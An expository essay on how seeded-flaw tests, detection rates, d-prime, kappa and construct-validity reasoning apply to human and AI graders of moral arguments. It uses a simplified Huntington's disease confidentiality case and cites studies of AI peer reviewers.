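# What catching planted errors shows about a grader's ability to judge moral arguments

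## What a seeded-flaw test is and what a grade for moral quality is meant to measure

A seeded-flaw test measures how well a grader finds mistakes in an argument. The grader is a person or an AI system that scores the argument or comments on it. The tester takes a text that seems sound, called the clean version, and plants a defect in it, called a seeded flaw. The grader then gets the altered text without being told where the defect is. The share of seeded flaws that a grader reports is its detection rate. Because the tester planted each flaw, nobody has to argue afterwards about whether it exists.

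Medical journals have tried seeded-flaw tests on their human reviewers, and several research groups have recently used them on AI systems that review scientific papers. The tests are more awkward to apply to moral arguments. Teachers mark ethics essays, and some researchers want AI systems to mark moral reasoning too. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers on evaluating the moral competence of language models, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar hope for automatic graders good enough to train other models. A model trained that way will learn to produce whatever its grader rewards, so anyone who builds such a grader needs to know how much to conclude from a high detection rate.

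### The test, step by step

The most developed seeded-flaw tests use scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) took 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and made four copies of each, leaving one unaltered. Each of the other three contained four planted errors, one of each type (citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues), which the team had graded in advance as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might be a figure in the abstract that differs from the body in its second decimal place, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. An AI model wrote the edits, and a mechanical check removed the ones that failed.

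Twelve reviewing systems then wrote reports on the copies without knowing what had been planted in them. Three AI judges from different companies compared each report with the list of planted errors and voted on which ones it had caught. The best system caught 70.6 per cent of the 177 errors in the astrophysics papers, while two small open-weight reviewers caught almost none. The clean copies also let the team count false alarms, where a system reported a flaw that was not there.

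One easily overlooked choice in this procedure is how hard to make the flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and had to start again because the first batch was too easy for the models. He made harder errors by deleting things, such as the sentence that explains how a study calculated its main measure. Seven of the final 100 escaped every system he tried, and all seven were deletions. *FLAWS* (2025), another test on scientific papers, filtered out invalid errors and then easy ones. Only 7 per cent of the errors that GPT 5 proposed survived, compared with 39 per cent of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

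The tester must also decide whether a catch means a comment that names the flaw or a drop in the mark. The two need not agree. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) put a different error into each of seven copies of one project and had AI graders mark every copy three times. The unchanged project averaged 95 per cent. Only one error, a script that generated random numbers while claiming they were real earthquake data, lowered the marks substantially. A headline that misreported the main finding made little difference. The marks alone don't show whether the graders missed the other six errors or saw them and thought them minor. The detection rate, as used here, counts reports of the flaw, so a grader's marks are separate evidence.

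The steps are the same for a moral argument, but on a smaller scale. The tester picks a short argument, checks its logic and facts, and changes only one thing. Graders see the flawed and clean versions without knowing which is which, and the tester counts how often they report the change. The edit should be small because a grader can catch a planted sentence from its style alone if it reads worse than the sentences around it.

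### Why testers plant flaws that nobody disputes

A tester needs to know the right answer, but hard moral questions have no agreed answer. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, write that morally charged real-life decisions "cannot be checked against an answer key". Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, place ethics among what they call conceptual questions, where nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments.

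The usual workaround is to use other people's judgments as the answer key. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared a model's moral verdicts with some reference standard, often the judgments of paid online workers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, and that different ways of combining their judgments yield different "truths" with no way to choose among them. A seeded-flaw test that planted a moral mistake would have the same problem. If the tester inserted the premise that only consequences matter and counted it as a flaw, a grader who accepts that premise would fail the test for disagreeing with the tester.

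A utilitarian and a Kantian can both recognise an uncontroversial flaw, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow, a contradiction or a wrong medical fact. Researchers who test scientific reviewers also choose uncontroversial flaws, for similar reasons. Zubeldia and colleagues restrict themselves to "objective, localisable" issues and leave aside significance, novelty and the overall quality of a review because these are harder to quantify. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the planted errors include numbers in an abstract that conflict with the results, as well as conclusions that contradict the rest of the paper, and the experimenters checked that a reviewer could detect them.

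Some judgments about arguments seem better than others even beyond such errors, where a tester has no answer key. Cooper and colleagues argue that people can evaluate philosophical arguments with less controversy than philosophical conclusions, especially when they see an argument next to the position it attacks. For example, the objection that utilitarianism breaks down when the amount of well-being is infinite is nearly irrelevant to someone who has defended utilitarianism only for finite cases. A grader can recognize this without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. The team rated 951 critiques for qualities such as how central the attacked point was and how successfully the critique attacked it. They report that some subjectivity remained in the ratings.

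### Four parts of moral quality

Moral quality means how good an argument is as moral reasoning, which is separate from whether its conclusion is correct or the grader agrees with it. *MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark that scores moral reasoning against lists of criteria written by experts. In one check, two groups of experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions on the same 30 cases. The two groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a gap small enough to be chance. So a scoring scheme can reward good reasoning on either side of a dilemma, at least when specialists write both the criteria and the arguments.

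The quality of a moral argument has four parts:

1. **Inference and fact.** The conclusion follows from the premises, and the factual claims are true.
2. **Premise plausibility.** The moral starting assumptions are believable, quite apart from what follows from them.
3. **Weight.** Each consideration counts for as much as it should against the others in this case.
4. **Moral insight.** The argument brings out a morally important feature or connection that others have missed.

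Others divide the subject differently. Henselmans and colleagues use the philosopher Trudy Govier's three conditions for a cogent argument: its premises are acceptable, they are relevant to the conclusion, and together they give adequate grounds for it. A false statement about medicine and an unbelievable moral rule both fail the first condition. In a seeded-flaw test it is useful to separate them, because the tester can look up the medical statement. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, list four abilities: identifying the morally relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing the considerations, and recommending an action that fits. These are steps in working through a case, whereas the four parts above are what a grader should look for in the finished text, though both lists include weighing.

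*Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024), a survey on argument quality in general, distinguishes minimal quality, what an argument should at least achieve or avoid, from maximal quality, what it would ideally be. Checking for fallacies tests minimal quality. Moral insight belongs to maximal quality if anything does, because an argument can lack it and still contain no mistakes. Plausible premises and fitting weights for the considerations involved fall somewhere in between, because a monstrous premise ruins an argument, but believability comes in degrees.

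### What a score can stand for

Nobody can directly measure the ability to judge moral arguments the way one measures height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that social scientists call such a quantity a construct and estimate it from performance on tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define it similarly for AI benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, and found that only 53.4 per cent of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence for it.

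The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the meaning people read into a test's scores, not to the test itself. A written driving exam may be excellent evidence that someone knows the road signs but weak evidence that they can drive. So we can't judge whether a test is valid until we know what someone wants to conclude from its scores.

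Messick named two ways in which a score can mislead. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the ability, as the written driving exam does because nobody has to steer. In construct-irrelevant variance, something outside the ability affects the score, as when a grader catches a planted sentence because its style differs from the surrounding text. Underrepresentation is a particular danger when an ability has several components, and the ability to judge moral quality has at least the four listed above. Bean and colleagues advise testing each component of such an ability separately.

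### A doctor, a patient and his daughter

The running example is based on a real dispute. In 2007 a man in England killed his wife, and a court sent him to hospital. Staff there suspected Huntington's disease, a progressive and eventually fatal disease of the nervous system, and confirmed the diagnosis in 2009. According to NHS Resolution's *Case of note*, he insisted that staff not tell his daughters. One daughter, who was pregnant at the time, later sued.

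The Centre for Medical Ethics and Law's *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust and others* sets out the High Court's 2020 ruling that a hospital trust had owed the claimant a duty to balance her interest in knowing against her father's confidentiality and the public interest in confidentiality generally. She still lost, because the judge found that the staff had balanced these interests reasonably.

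In a simplified example, a patient with Huntington's disease asks his doctor not to tell his adult daughter. The example assumes that no treatment stops the disease, and it includes six short arguments that the doctor must not tell her.

- **Version A.** A doctor may break a confidence only if this is likely to prevent serious harm to another person. Telling the daughter will not prevent serious harm, since no treatment stops the disease. So the doctor may not tell her.
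- **Version B.** The same, except that the first sentence has "if" in place of "only if".
- **Version C.** The same as A, except that the reason why telling her prevents no harm is that children of patients run no raised risk of the disease.
- **Version D.** A confidence may never be broken, whatever the harm. So the doctor may not tell her.
- **Version E.** The daughter has a real interest in knowing, because she could plan her life around it. But the disclosure would embarrass her father, and his embarrassment outweighs her interest. So the doctor may not tell her.
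- **Version F.** The same as A, with an added remark: genetic information may belong to the family as well as the patient, so it isn't obvious that the confidence is the father's alone to keep.

Version A has no planted flaw. If preventing serious harm is the only thing that permits disclosure, and disclosure here prevents none, then disclosure is not permitted. A one-word change makes version B invalid. Its rule gives one situation in which the doctor may speak but doesn't exclude others, so the absence of that situation doesn't show that the doctor must stay silent. Version C is logically valid but gets a fact wrong. Newman (2020) explains in *Patient confidentiality to breach or not to breach* that each child of a patient has a 50 per cent chance of developing the disease, usually as an adult. A reader can see what is wrong with B or C without having a view on medical confidentiality.

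Version D is logically valid and makes no factual claim a grader could look up. Its flaw is its moral rule, which would keep a doctor silent about a patient's plan to poison someone. Most people will find that rule very hard to believe, though a determined absolutist about confidentiality could accept it. Version E addresses both interests but gets the balance wrong, or at least gives no reason for striking it there. Version F has no flaw, and it makes a point the others lack. That point isn't far-fetched. *High Court finds no obligation on Trusts to breach patient confidentiality* (2020), by the law firm Capsticks, describes the judge as recognising that father and daughter had competing interests in the genetic information.

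Even A is clean only in the sense that it has no uncontroversial flaw, which is all the test requires of a clean version. A good grader could still say plenty about it. For example, its second sentence takes "serious harm" to mean the illness itself. Someone who thinks that having children in ignorance of the risk is also a serious harm will reject that sentence, perhaps rightly.

Suppose a grader reads all six versions several times in mixed order. It flags the broken inference in B and the false risk in C every time, so its detection rate on the two uncontroversial flaws is 100 per cent. It reports no error in A, and it gives A, D, E and F the same mark.

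## How to read a detection rate on its own terms

The 100 per cent detection rate in the Huntington's example rests on only two flaws. Repeating the test with the same two arguments would show whether the grader is consistent about them, not how it would handle others, so a usable test needs many different flaws. Suppose a tester writes 50 short moral arguments about different cases, makes a copy of each with one uncontroversial flaw added, and finds that a grader reports 46 of the flaws, a detection rate of 92 per cent.

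### How precise the rate is

Fifty other flaws of the same difficulty would probably have given a slightly different count. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a margin of error around a proportion. Roughly, it is the range of true rates under which 46 catches out of 50 would not be a surprising result. Write p for the observed share, n for the number of flaws, and k for 1.96, the value that goes with 95 per cent confidence. Then:

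centre = (p + k²/(2n)) ÷ (1 + k²/n)

half-width = k × √(p(1 − p)/n + k²/(4n²)) ÷ (1 + k²/n)

With p = 0.92 and n = 50, the centre is 0.890 and the half-width is 0.078, so the interval runs from about 81 to 97 per cent. It extends further below 92 than above because no rate can exceed 100. The simpler textbook formula (the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) is unreliable near 0 and 100 per cent. For a grader that catches 50 out of 50, it gives a margin of zero, as if the grader could never miss an error. The Wilson interval for 50 out of 50 is about 93 to 100 per cent, and for the two out of two in the Huntington's example it is about 34 to 100.

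The formula treats the 50 flaws as independent. If the tester had planted five flaws in each of ten arguments, a grader that misread one argument might miss all five, and the true margin would be wider. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) account for this by resampling whole clusters of related items when they compute intervals in *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of sound and flawed solutions with expert notes on the errors.

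### False alarms and d′

A grader that marks every argument as flawed has a detection rate of 100 per cent. To rule this out, the tester also needs to know how often the grader reports a flaw in the 50 clean versions.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, combines the two rates into one measure. Imagine that every text raises some level of suspicion in the grader, and that flawed texts raise more on average. The levels vary from text to text, so they form two overlapping bell curves, one for clean texts and one for flawed texts. The grader reports a flaw whenever its suspicion passes a certain threshold. A lower threshold means more catches and more false alarms, but it doesn't move the curves. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it measures how well the grader tells flawed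 texts from clean ones wherever it sets its threshold:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.92) is 1.41 and z(0.10) is −1.28. If the grader that caught 46 errors raises a false alarm on 5 of the 50 clean versions, its d′ is 1.41 + 1.28, or about 2.7. If it raises 20 false alarms, its d′ falls to about 1.7, even though its detection rate is still 92 per cent.

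The table compares four imaginary graders. Its last column assumes that the same rates hold in ordinary use, where only one argument in ten is flawed.

| Flaws caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 50 | d′ | Share of reported flaws that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 5 | 2.7 | 51% |
| 46 | 20 | 1.7 | 20% |
| 30 | 1 | 2.3 | 77% |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 10% |

The grader with 30 catches looks poor on detection rate alone, but it separates flawed from clean arguments better than the one with 46 catches and 20 false alarms. Which is more useful depends on the job. An editor who will check every report by hand may accept false alarms to get the extra catches. False alarms are a bigger risk for someone who uses the grader's verdicts to train another model, because that model would learn to avoid good reasoning.

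With samples this small, d′ also has a wide margin of error. The usual approximation gives a range of roughly 2.0 to 3.4 for the first grader and 1.0 to 2.3 for the second. d′ cannot be calculated when a rate is exactly 0 or 100 per cent, so testers commonly add a half to each count and one to each total. This correction gives the grader that flags everything a d′ of zero.

False alarms are harder to define for moral arguments. A grader that objects to the narrow reading of "serious harm" in version A is being reasonable, and counting that as a false alarm would penalize it for thinking about ethics. The tester needs to set a rule in advance, and the obvious one is to count only claims of an uncontroversial flaw. It also helps to ask the grader for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the text contains such a flaw, followed by the reason. The tester can then calculate d′ from the verdicts and use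 the reasons to check whether the grader found the planted flaw.

### Agreement that chance would produce anyway

Many reports on AI graders give only the percentage of verdicts that match an answer key, without a detection rate or d′. The first grader in the table matches the key on 46 flawed and 45 clean texts, or 91 of 100, but coin flips would match it on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible gain over chance. For this grader, kappa is (0.91 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.82. The correction matters most when a test contains few clean texts. With 90 flawed texts and 10 clean ones, a grader that flags everything agrees with the key 90 per cent of the time but has a kappa of zero.

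The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be large. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 AI judges on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where judges choose between two answers and are scored against human preferences, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The judge with the highest kappa agreed with the humans 85 per cent of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement may not explain the whole gap, because the raw figure excludes comparisons that humans called a tie. The gap averaged about 24 and 10 points on the other two benchmarks.

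The same audit shows that a grader can be consistent without being accurate, because it can repeat the same mistake. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly the same verdicts whenever Norman and colleagues repeated the test, but both clearly favoured answers in one position over the other.

Some reliability statistics hardly describe the grader. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) applies KR-20, which measures how consistent a set of yes-or-no items are with each other, to the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5. The result was 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 for verdicts with no scoring errors. The 0.52 therefore mostly reflects a property of the answers being scored, not the judge's reliability.

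### How the flaws and the scoring set the rate

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which flaws the tester drew, but not for the tester's choice of what kind of flaws to draw from, which can change the result far more. The first batch of errors that Litvak planted proved too easy and would have made the AI models look excellent. On the 100 errors that replaced it, the models caught between 30 and 71.

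Pooling every system's reports raised the total to 93, so the systems often missed different errors. Running one model three times added nothing, so a tester who wants better coverage should combine different graders. The seven omissions that every system missed should worry anyone who wants to grade moral arguments, because a one-sided argument's only flaw may be what it leaves out.

Litvak didn't measure false positives, which could matter given how many comments the systems made. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, the best system, made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. With reasoning switched off, it made 704 comments and caught 66. Systems that made more comments generally caught more planted errors, but nobody checked whether their other comments were correct. The papers presumably had natural flaws too, so a comment that didn't match a planted error could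 have identified a real flaw or invented one. Without knowing which, we can't compute d′ for any of these systems.

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) report much lower rates in *ProReviewer*. ProReviewer is an AI reviewer that logs claims and open questions as it reads, then goes back to check them. They ran it and several rivals on 115 AI papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. ProReviewer caught 27 per cent of the errors, the next best system caught 21 per cent, and two others caught 5 per cent or less.

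A detection rate depends on the grader, the flaws in the test and the scoring rule, so two graders' rates are comparable only when the flaws and the scoring are the same. Litvak's winner scored 71 per cent, nearly three times ProReviewer's rate, but this doesn't show that it is nearly three times as good. The two tests used different papers and different kinds of error, and Fang and colleagues counted a catch only if the final review listed the error among the paper's weaknesses. ProReviewer also runs on a small model with 8 billion parameters, whereas Litvak's best systems were large commercial ones.

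The scoring rule alone can change a detection rate fourfold. In *FLAWS*, each model could name up to ten suspicious passages in a paper, ranked by importance. In the same set of GPT 5 answers, the planted error appeared anywhere on the list for 39.1 per cent of papers, in the top three for 19.2 per cent, and in first place for 9.0 per cent.

Those rates are also low by design, because the team discarded any error that the model that planted it could then find. GPT 5 caught 44.0 per cent of the surviving errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30.9 per cent of its own, as one would expect after the team removed the ones it had already found. This filtering makes it easier to compare graders, which would all score near the top on an easy test, but it also means that the absolute rate has little meaning. Detection also depends on the instructions. *FLAWS* cites experiments by Liu and Shah (2023) in which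 GPT-4 did badly at finding flaws when they asked it to review a paper and better when they asked it to look for errors.

Someone who tests a grader on moral arguments could publish a few of the planted flaws with the results. A reader who learns only that the grader caught 92 per cent of "invalid inferences" can't tell whether these were subtle, like the switch from "only if" to "if" in version B, or obvious, like a conclusion about a different patient.

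### Suspecting a flaw, naming it and marking it down

A grader can sense that an argument is flawed without knowing what the flaw is. Recchia and colleagues tested for this by asking AI models, the newest from early 2025, whether a solution was sound or flawed, then comparing the error each model named with a reference error described by an expert. On hard science questions, GPT-4o judged soundness about as well as the best models but was much worse at identifying the error. Human experts struggled too. On a set of medical answers chosen to be difficult, a single clinician correctly judged 58 per cent as sound or flawed, but named the reference error in only 34 per cent of the flawed ones.

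In tests by Recchia and colleagues, experts read explanations of whether a computer program worked and said what was wrong with them. They identified the problem in about 60 per cent of cases when the explanation reached the wrong verdict, but in only 26 per cent when it reached the right verdict through bad reasoning. The researchers point out that some of that drop may come from real ambiguity about what the error was. But the drop also fits the familiar experience of reading less critically when one agrees with the conclusion, which is a reason to plant flaws in arguments on both sides of a moral question.

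A grader may also notice a flaw without reporting it. ProReviewer wrote some errors in its log while reading but left them out of its review. Fang and colleagues reasonably counted these as misses, since an author who receives the review never learns about them. A tester who wants to measure what a grader can detect, rather than what it reports, would have to count the errors in the log as well.

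*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) tests whether broken logic changes a review's comments or score. The study started with 133 papers that AI conferences had accepted. An AI model traced how each paper's results support its conclusions and how the conclusions support its main findings, then broke one of these links, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause or by shrinking a result that a conclusion needed. This produced 391 damaged versions, which the study compared with 540 versions containing harmless edits, such as British spelling in place of American. Three researchers examined a sample of the damaged versions and judged that 90 per cent of the edits made the paper less sound.

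Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed the originals and the edited versions. Dycke and Gurevych compared the reviews on three measures: the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive remarks, and the overall score. A reviewer that detected broken logic should have reacted more strongly to the damaged versions than to the harmless ones. None did so to a statistically significant degree on any measure. To check that the method could have found a difference, Dycke and Gurevych simulated a reviewer that added a comment on the planted flaw and lowered its score. The simulated reviewer stood out clearly on all three measures.

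Harmless changes to spelling or layout were enough to alter much of what the automatic reviewers wrote. In a sample of 48 papers, the overlap between the points made about the original and those made about its harmless variant ranged from 27 to 57 per cent, depending on the reviewer. A tester who compared only flawed and clean versions could easily mistake this variation for a reaction to the flaw. The equivalent control for version B would be a copy of version A with its first sentence reworded but its logic intact, for example "Only if it is likely to prevent serious harm to another person may a doctor break a confidence".

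Reviewers can catch some errors even when the average effect is too small to detect, because a few catches can be lost in an average over many long and variable reviews. ProReviewer's 115 test papers came from this collection, and Fang and colleagues, who searched each review for the specific error, found some catches. TreeReview, one of the systems in both studies, caught 19 per cent in their study, although they ran it on a much newer model.

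Dycke and Gurevych consider failing their test more informative than passing it. They argue that a reviewer that doesn't react to broken logic under these controlled conditions will fail on real papers too, while one that does react may still do badly on the errors real authors make. The first claim is a bit strong, because a planted error can be subtler than most natural ones. But failing does seem more informative than passing, and the same should hold for moral arguments. A grader that misses blatant non sequiturs in short texts shouldn't be trusted with long ones, though catching them all isn't enough to justify that trust.

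### How human reviewers do

Human reviewers miss planted flaws too, not just AI. In a study published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues planted eight errors in a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. A few reviewers commented on four or five of the errors, more found one or two, and quite a lot found none.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger study at the same journal. The researchers randomly assigned 607 reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none, and had them review three papers, each with nine planted major errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, each paper also contained five minor errors and was read by at least 418 reviewers. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the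 third, or roughly 30 per cent. Training made little difference. Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

These numbers are not a fair baseline for AI graders, because a journal reviewer has a different job. A reviewer who finds a fatal error has little reason to look for eight more before advising the editor to reject the paper. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who noticed a serious flaw did tend to give harsher verdicts. The error caught most often was biased randomisation, meaning that the method of assigning patients to treatments was not really random. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection had identified it, compared with under 40 per cent of the other reviewers. A fair human baseline for a moral grader would come from people who read the same 100 texts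 under the same instructions.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Testers plant flaws because natural ones make a poor answer key. *FLAWS* lists several problems with using scientific papers that their authors have withdrawn, the obvious source of natural errors. The withdrawal note often doesn't say exactly what was wrong, and the paper may contain other unrecorded errors. Readers who criticise papers on public websites can also misunderstand them.

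Experts can mark natural errors by hand, but this is expensive and they won't always agree. For one part of *FindTheFlaws*, AI models wrote arguments about surgical cases and two medical reviewers checked every sentence. In about a fifth of the 2,383 sentences, only one reviewer saw a problem, and Recchia and colleagues left these sentences out of the scoring. That is sensible, but it shifts the test towards clear-cut errors, so even in a test on natural errors, the flaws may be less disputed than the ones people make. With moral arguments, this rule would probably exclude a larger share of sentences.

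Planted flaws have a different weakness, which is that they may not resemble the mistakes people make when they are trying to get an argument right. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge this about the parts of their collection where they introduced the errors. For a set of graduate-level science questions, they asked experts to write wrong solutions subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. This imitates a deceptive author well, but an honest author who has confused two senses of "harm" may make a quite different kind of error.

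McAleese and colleagues (2024) had earlier worked with both planted and natural bugs in computer code. They hired contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that a model had written, and used the results to train AI critics. Code can be checked by running it, and Recchia and colleagues kept a planted bug in their own programming set only if the altered program failed the tests that came with the problem. No such test exists for a moral argument, so someone has to read the altered version to confirm that the change made it invalid.

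Even if each planted flaw looks natural, the test may not contain the same mixture of flaws as real essays. Suppose a grader catches 95 per cent of false facts but only 60 per cent of invalid inferences. A test with equal numbers of both gives a detection rate of about 78 per cent. If four out of five uncontroversial flaws in real moral essays are invalid inferences and the rest are false facts, the grader will catch about 67 per cent of them. So the tester should report a rate for each type of flaw, which readers can weight by the mixture they expect.

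Nobody seems to know the real mixture of errors, even for psychology papers. Litvak suggests estimating it from the graders' own results. If they catch 10 per cent of one type of error, the estimate for that type would be ten times the number they report. He concedes that this doesn't work for types that no system catches, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

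## Why catching errors does not by itself show moral judgment

Suppose that, in a careful test, a grader caught 46 of 50 planted flaws, raised few false alarms, and did about as well on some natural flaws. A higher detection rate or a narrower margin of error wouldn't help show that it is a good judge of moral arguments, because both concern how well it finds mistakes.

### From a detection rate to a decision

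Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before AI graders existed. A tester can check a pilot aptitude test against how well people later fly, but no such outcome exists for intelligence or a personality trait. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that testers in this position state how the quality should relate to other things, then check whether the scores fit. They called this set of expected relationships a nomological network. For example, experienced ethicists should score higher than beginners on a test of moral judgment, and the scores should agree more with other tests of moral judgment than with a spelling test. If they don't, the test or the theory behind it is flawed.

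Messick's 1989 framework sorts evidence for validity into five kinds. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, list them as the content of the test, the process that turns a performance into a record, the way the items relate to one another, the relation of the scores to other measures, and the consequences of using the test. Repeating every run and reporting kappa gives a tester some evidence about the record and the items. But Cook and Hatala point out that no amount of evidence that scores are reliable settles the questions about content, other measures and consequences. They also criticize Messick's list for giving little help in deciding which evidence to collect first.

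Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, offered a way to decide. According to *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*, he set out his method in a 1990 essay, and it has two steps. The tester first writes down the whole chain of reasoning from the scores to the decision that someone will base on them, then examines the evidence for each link. Kane usually names four links. For the moral grader they are:

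1. Scoring: the tester matched the grader's reports to the planted flaws correctly, so it really did identify 46 of the 50.
2. Generalisation: it would identify a similar share of other uncontroversial flaws of the same kinds and difficulty.
3. Extrapolation: it would judge the moral quality of real arguments well.
4. Decision: it is therefore good enough to mark students' essays, or to train another model.

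Ordinary care is enough for scoring and generalisation, but the chain breaks at extrapolation. Extrapolation combines two steps, one from planted flaws to natural ones and one from finding flaws to judging moral quality. It helps to treat these separately. Kane allows this, since *The interpretation-use argument* quotes him as saying that he meant his four links "as examples and not as a checklist".

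A grader that catches planted flaws may not catch natural ones, but both tasks use the same skill. Cook and Hatala write about medical simulations, where examiners face a similar uncertainty because they rarely care about a trainee's performance in the simulation for its own sake. A trainee who performs a lumbar puncture on a manikin is still performing a lumbar puncture. Judging an argument's moral quality, however, takes a different skill from finding its flaws. Treating success at finding flaws as evidence of moral judgment is like concluding that trainees can perform a lumbar puncture because they can tell a sterile needle from a used one, which matters a great deal but is not the same as performing the procedure.

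The gap between catching errors and judging moral quality matters for some decisions but not others. An editor who wants only a check on logic and facts does not need to infer moral quality, and the rest of the inference from the test results may hold up well for that purpose. Cook and Hatala give a medical example of a test that suits one use and not another. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it often gives high readings in healthy men and leads to needless biopsies. It remains useful for following patients after diagnosis and treatment.

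Designers of AI tests often leave extrapolation, Kane's third link, unsupported. It needs comparisons with more realistic settings and with other benchmarks for similar abilities, but Bean and colleagues found that only 31.2 per cent of the benchmark papers they reviewed included the first and 35.2 per cent the second. Even when papers offered some evidence of validity, it could be no more than a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. These percentages are approximate because, where two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52. The review also covered only conference papers, not the benchmarks that companies release on their own.

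### What the choice of flaws leaves out

Testers plant uncontroversial flaws so that nobody will dispute the answer key, but this excludes the items on which moral judgment would make a difference. One grader might believe that a doctor may never break a confidence, even to stop a murder, while another finds this absurd. If they have the same grasp of logic and the same knowledge of medicine, they will agree about every invalid inference and every false statement about Huntington's disease. Their detection rates will be identical, however many flaws of this kind testers add.

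A test item can distinguish good judges of moral arguments from bad ones only if the two groups would answer it differently. The more strictly a tester screens out controversial items, the less disputable the answer key becomes, but the less moral judgment the test requires. Careful screening therefore increases construct underrepresentation, which means the test leaves out more of the ability it is meant to measure.

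Bean and colleagues describe a milder case in mathematics. Some AI benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American school competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those questions wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers. The easy arithmetic comes from reusing an existing exam, so a tester could fix the problem by writing new questions with larger numbers. A tester of moral graders has no equally simple fix, because adding contested items means giving up the undisputed answer key.

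A grader needs moral understanding to find some uncontroversial flaws. Suppose an argument uses "harm" for serious injury in one premise and for any disappointment in the next. Utilitarians and Kantians will both call this an equivocation, but a grader needs some grasp of what "harm" means in moral talk to see it. So a test limited to uncontroversial flaws still requires some moral understanding. But this is mostly an understanding of moral words, and someone can understand "harm" and "confidence" perfectly well while badly misjudging which harms justify breaking a confidence.

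The tester could plant contested moral mistakes and use human judgments as the answer key. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show how this can go wrong even for the simpler question of whether a comment is toxic. A rater may think that "yes" and "no" are both reasonable answers, but the form allows only one. People and AI judges can choose differently in such cases, so the agreement between them partly measures how each chooses between reasonable answers. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. When they validated the judges in the usual way, they picked a model that performed 34 per cent worse than the one they picked when they allowed for several reasonable answers.

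Guerdan and colleagues instead propose letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. A tester could adapt this by asking several ethicists which verdicts on an argument are defensible, and penalising a grader only for a verdict that none of them would defend. This would bring some moral judgment back into the test, but the result would depend on which ethicists the tester asked, a problem that uncontroversial flaws were meant to avoid.

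### A grader with no moral judgment at all

Mathematicians use proof checkers, programs that mechanically check whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones. A hypothetical grader could translate a moral argument into formal logic, run a proof checker on it, and look up every factual claim in a complete and accurate database. It would report any step that doesn't follow and any false factual claim, but nothing else.

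This grader would catch 100 per cent of invalid inferences and false facts, with no false alarms. But it has no means of judging right and wrong. Suppose someone argues that landlords may do whatever amuses them, that it would amuse Mr Smith to evict a family in midwinter, and that he may therefore evict them. If Mr Smith is a landlord and the eviction would amuse him, the grader would find no error.

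The proof checker example works well only if the test arguments state every step. People usually leave premises out, so a strict proof checker would flag almost everything they write. The grader could supply whatever premise makes a step valid, but if it does this too freely, it will start repairing the planted flaws. Suppose an argument says a doctor may speak if this prevents serious harm, and concludes that the doctor may not speak otherwise. Adding the premise that the doctor may speak in no other case makes the argument valid. To choose which premises to supply, a grader needs a sense of what the author probably meant, and perhaps of what a sensible person would believe. A perfect score on loosely written arguments would therefore be harder to get without any feel for the subject. But testers tend to use short arguments with explicit steps, because it is easier to verify that these contain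 exactly one flaw.

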